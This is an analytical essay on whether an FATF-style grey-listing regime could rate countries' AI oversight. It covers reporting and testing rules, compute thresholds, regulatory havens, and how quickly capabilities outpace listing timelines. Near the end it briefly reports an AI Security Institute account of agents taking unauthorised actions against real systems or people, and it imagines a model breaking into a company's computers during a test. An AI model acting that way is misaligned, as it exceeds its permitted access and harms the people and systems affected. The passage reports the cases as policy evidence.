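Some rules are easy to grade. Schwab and colleagues divide a duty to report incidents into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to a company that doesn't send it. An assessor can check each part by reading the law. Only three provisions in the whole collection, two European and one that applied to Brazil's courts, had both a deadline and a penalty. Even the EU's main reporting duty for the most powerful models has no fixed deadline and requires reports only "without undue delay".

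Countries would also score poorly on testing rules. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. Nearly every country would therefore fail a standard set at the EU's level, and a standard that most could pass would require very little. Low initial scores need not rule out ratings, since compliance with the FATF's standards was only 36% in 2012 by its own figures, but its members had by then long agreed on what measures countries should have.

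The EU and South Korea, the two places with binding rules for developers, also differ in which models they cover. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and its extra duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and poses a severe risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore exempt from those duties, while the EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, although its developer can argue otherwise. An assessor would have to decide that the EU's threshold was right before calling South Korea's law deficient.

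The choice of criteria would also affect which countries rated well. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU has the fullest coverage. A Chinese-led team might choose different categories. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents China's rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content as ways to reduce risk. It takes some of its data from an index that already rates countries' AI governance. Anyone can publish an index, but the FATF's grades carry weight because governments agreed to its method and let its assessors in.

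### Why effectiveness would be harder to rate

A desk review of laws would underrate AI oversight in Japan and the United Arab Emirates, because companies in both countries also follow official guidance. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence.

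The FATF has dealt with a similar problem in banking by giving countries credit for official guidance if the wording is mandatory and firms face penalties for ignoring it. An AI body could copy that rule, but it would still need interviews to find out whether firms really faced the penalties. Schwab and colleagues did not try to observe whether companies sent reports or whether authorities acted on them.

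The small number of cases would also make AI oversight hard to rate. FATF assessors can look at hundreds of suspicious transaction reports and a few years of prosecutions, while a country with one leading developer might have four new models to review in a year. If its regulator approved all four, an assessor could not tell from the count alone whether the models were safe or the regulator was careless.

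To rate a country's oversight of AI, an assessor would have to judge the tests themselves. Safety testing was the most common kind in the twenty jurisdictions, appearing in 21 provisions, but most of these did not specify what result would count as a failure. An assessor could therefore confirm that a test took place without learning whether the model should have passed. Closer inspection would mean seeing the model or its detailed results, which could leak secrets. That risk led Trager and colleagues to prefer certifying states.

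Technical skill and legal power are also often held by different bodies. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding tests of frontier models, yet it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. It might earn a high grade for expertise and a low one for powers, and an overall rating would hide the difference.

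AI could make some of this work faster. Schwab and colleagues used a language model to help extract about 80% of their records, and a researcher checked each one against the original law. Judging a regulator's tests is a different task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful. For now, a rating body could probably automate much of its reading of laws but would still need scarce human experts to assess effectiveness.

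### Who would be on the list

If an AI body listed every country without adequate laws, most of the countries on the list would be ones that train no powerful models. South Africa would be an obvious candidate, because Schwab and colleagues found no rules there that met their criteria, and the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. But listing South Africa would do little to make the leading models safer.

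The FATF prioritizes badly rated countries with large financial sectors. An AI body that prioritized large AI sectors would start with the United States, where companies build the strongest models, and China, where companies build the best open-weight models.

Rating the United States would be awkward. An assessor could give it some credit for state laws, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. But California's law relies on publication, reporting and fines. In October 2026 Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A strict assessor would probably expect a regulator to have that power already.

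China has national rules for generative AI. If the standard gave much weight to binding national law, China could score higher than the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. If it gave more weight to independent oversight, the order might reverse, and Beijing would object. The World Internet Conference's contributors want a framework centred on the United Nations, and they criticise export controls as the product of a "zero-sum game mindset". They would be unlikely to welcome a list that a group of Western countries enforced by withholding chips.

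A list that named the leading AI countries would target governments whose support it needed. The FATF has rarely faced this problem, because its most powerful members wrote the standards and have stayed off its lists. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they noted that the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

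One compromise is to rate each country on what it hosts. A state with large data centres would need rules on who can rent them, and one with a leading developer would also need a regulator able to test models and stop a release. A state with neither might need only a way to report incidents. Many poor countries would then avoid having to set up regulators for an industry they don't have, but the United States and China would face the longest lists of requirements.

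### The case for watching small states anyway

Supporters of a list can reply that small states will matter later. Once the leading states regulate strictly, a developer that dislikes the rules may look to train its models elsewhere, and it would have more places to choose from as training becomes cheaper. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Small states might also accept rules more readily now, before they have an AI industry to protect.

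There isn't much evidence yet that developers move to avoid safety rules. In the clearest case of companies going abroad to escape restrictions, Chinese developers rented chips in South-east Asia, but they were avoiding American export controls. Their example shows that developers will readily move their computing when the gain is large enough, but not that they would do so to avoid publishing a safety framework.

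Some governments hope to attract developers with stable laws. Austria wants to bring leading AI laboratories to the EU, and Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, argues that legal stability has become more attractive as American politics disrupts companies such as Anthropic. But Toma doubts that regulation alone can make up for Europe's shortage of compute. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that US executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now call his ad hoc interventions worse than anything President Biden proposed. They seem to dislike unpredictable rules more than regulation itself, at least while the rules are fairly light.

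Moving a company is also expensive. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes one such move, though the company was probably not trying to avoid regulation, since the US has no federal law for frontier AI. Moving may achieve little, because the EU's rules apply to every developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A developer that wants to avoid them has to give up European customers. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld a new Llama model from the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

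AI companies may not have moved away in large numbers simply because the rules are still too new and too light to drive them out. The rules also have a gap that a haven could exploit. The EU's duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, so a company could avoid most of them by training a powerful model abroad and using it only for its own research. That company would benefit from a country with no rules, and customers elsewhere might never know the model existed.

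### How much AI could change during one listing

Monaco makes a useful test of speed because it was a fairly quick reformer. Even so, it spent 28 months on the grey list.

AI progress over such a period can be estimated from a measure called the time horizon. METR gives models tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people four hours, its time horizon is four hours. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The growth over Monaco's time on the list would be:

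2^(28 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2^7.8 ≈ 220

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks. Multiplying that by 220 gives roughly 5,900 hours, or three years of full-time work. The same calculation works for other parts of the FATF's process.

| Part of the FATF's process | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage of Monaco's delisting | 4 | 1.1 | 2-fold |
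| From evaluation report to listing, in four recent cases | 17–20 | 4.7–5.6 | 26- to 47-fold |
| Monaco's time on the grey list | 28 | 7.8 | 220-fold |
| Deadline for a country's Key Recommended Actions | 36 | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| From Monaco's evaluation report to its delisting | 46 | 12.8 | 7,000-fold |

Even the final check that followed Monaco's preliminary pass in June 2026 lasted longer than one doubling.

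The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change either way would put growth over 28 months between about 130-fold and 400-fold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend. The trend could also slow down or speed up, and the longer periods in the table extend it much further than anyone can safely predict.

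A 220-fold longer time horizon also doesn't mean 220 times the danger. METR's measure works best for tasks with checkable answers, and models have improved less at tasks that need judgment. But even a tenth of that growth would make a list of dangerous capabilities, or a set of tests for them, badly out of date.

Some parts of a standard would last longer than others. However capable the models become, a country will still need a regulator that can inspect a developer, receive incident reports and stop a release. Thresholds based on training compute would age much faster, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. A country could complete an action plan in 28 months and find that its new law no longer covered the models that had worried its assessors. The FATF has had this trouble even though financial crime changes more slowly than AI. Shankar notes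 that critics have sometimes found it slow to respond to new methods of financial crime.

### Faster ways to review and list countries

An AI body could put lasting duties in its main standard and leave thresholds and tests to a technical committee that revised them every few months. Countries' laws would refer to the latest version, as British law did with the FATF's lists. Governments would then be agreeing to thresholds they hadn't seen, and a parliament might resent a foreign committee deciding which of its country's companies needed a licence.

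Ratings could also expire. If they lasted one year, time horizons would grow about tenfold between reviews, compared with 1,000-fold over three years. But the rating body would then have to review 200 jurisdictions every year, whereas the FATF's six-year cycle requires about 33 reviews a year. It could manage this only by making the reviews much shallower or limiting them to the few dozen states with large data centres or important developers.

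A third option is to review a country soon after a serious incident, such as a model breaking into a real company's computers during a test. This would direct scarce experts to places where something had gone wrong. But reviewers would have to hear about the incident, and ten of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no reporting duty of their own. None of the jurisdictions studied has a binding duty to report near misses.

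Reviewing countries over the AI incidents they report could easily punish those that report honestly. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of nineteen cases, recorded across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems or people. A country that never looked for such cases would have nothing to report and would escape review. For this reason, India has planned a national incident database with no threat of penalty. An AI body could reduce this problem by reviewing countries for hiding incidents instead of for having them, but it would then need whistleblowers, researchers or victims abroad to reveal what governments had hidden.

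Provisional listing would be faster still. The body would name a country on the basis of its laws and public record, then send assessors to confirm or withdraw the decision. In Schwab and colleagues' study, five researchers gathered and coded the rules of twenty jurisdictions in less than eight weeks. A desk review could therefore reasonably take a few months, whereas the FATF takes well over a year to get from a visit to a listing.

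That delay gives a government time to correct mistakes and a reason to reform before anyone names it. A provisional list would remove much of that time and incentive. It would also make the errors of a desk review public, and Japan, where companies comply without a binding law, could be among the first countries wrongly named. A quick correction might not undo the damage, since Lagarda and Verastegui found that money flows recovered only partly when countries left the FATF's list. An AI body could limit the harm by asking governments to withhold penalties until assessors had visited, although companies might react to the listing alone.
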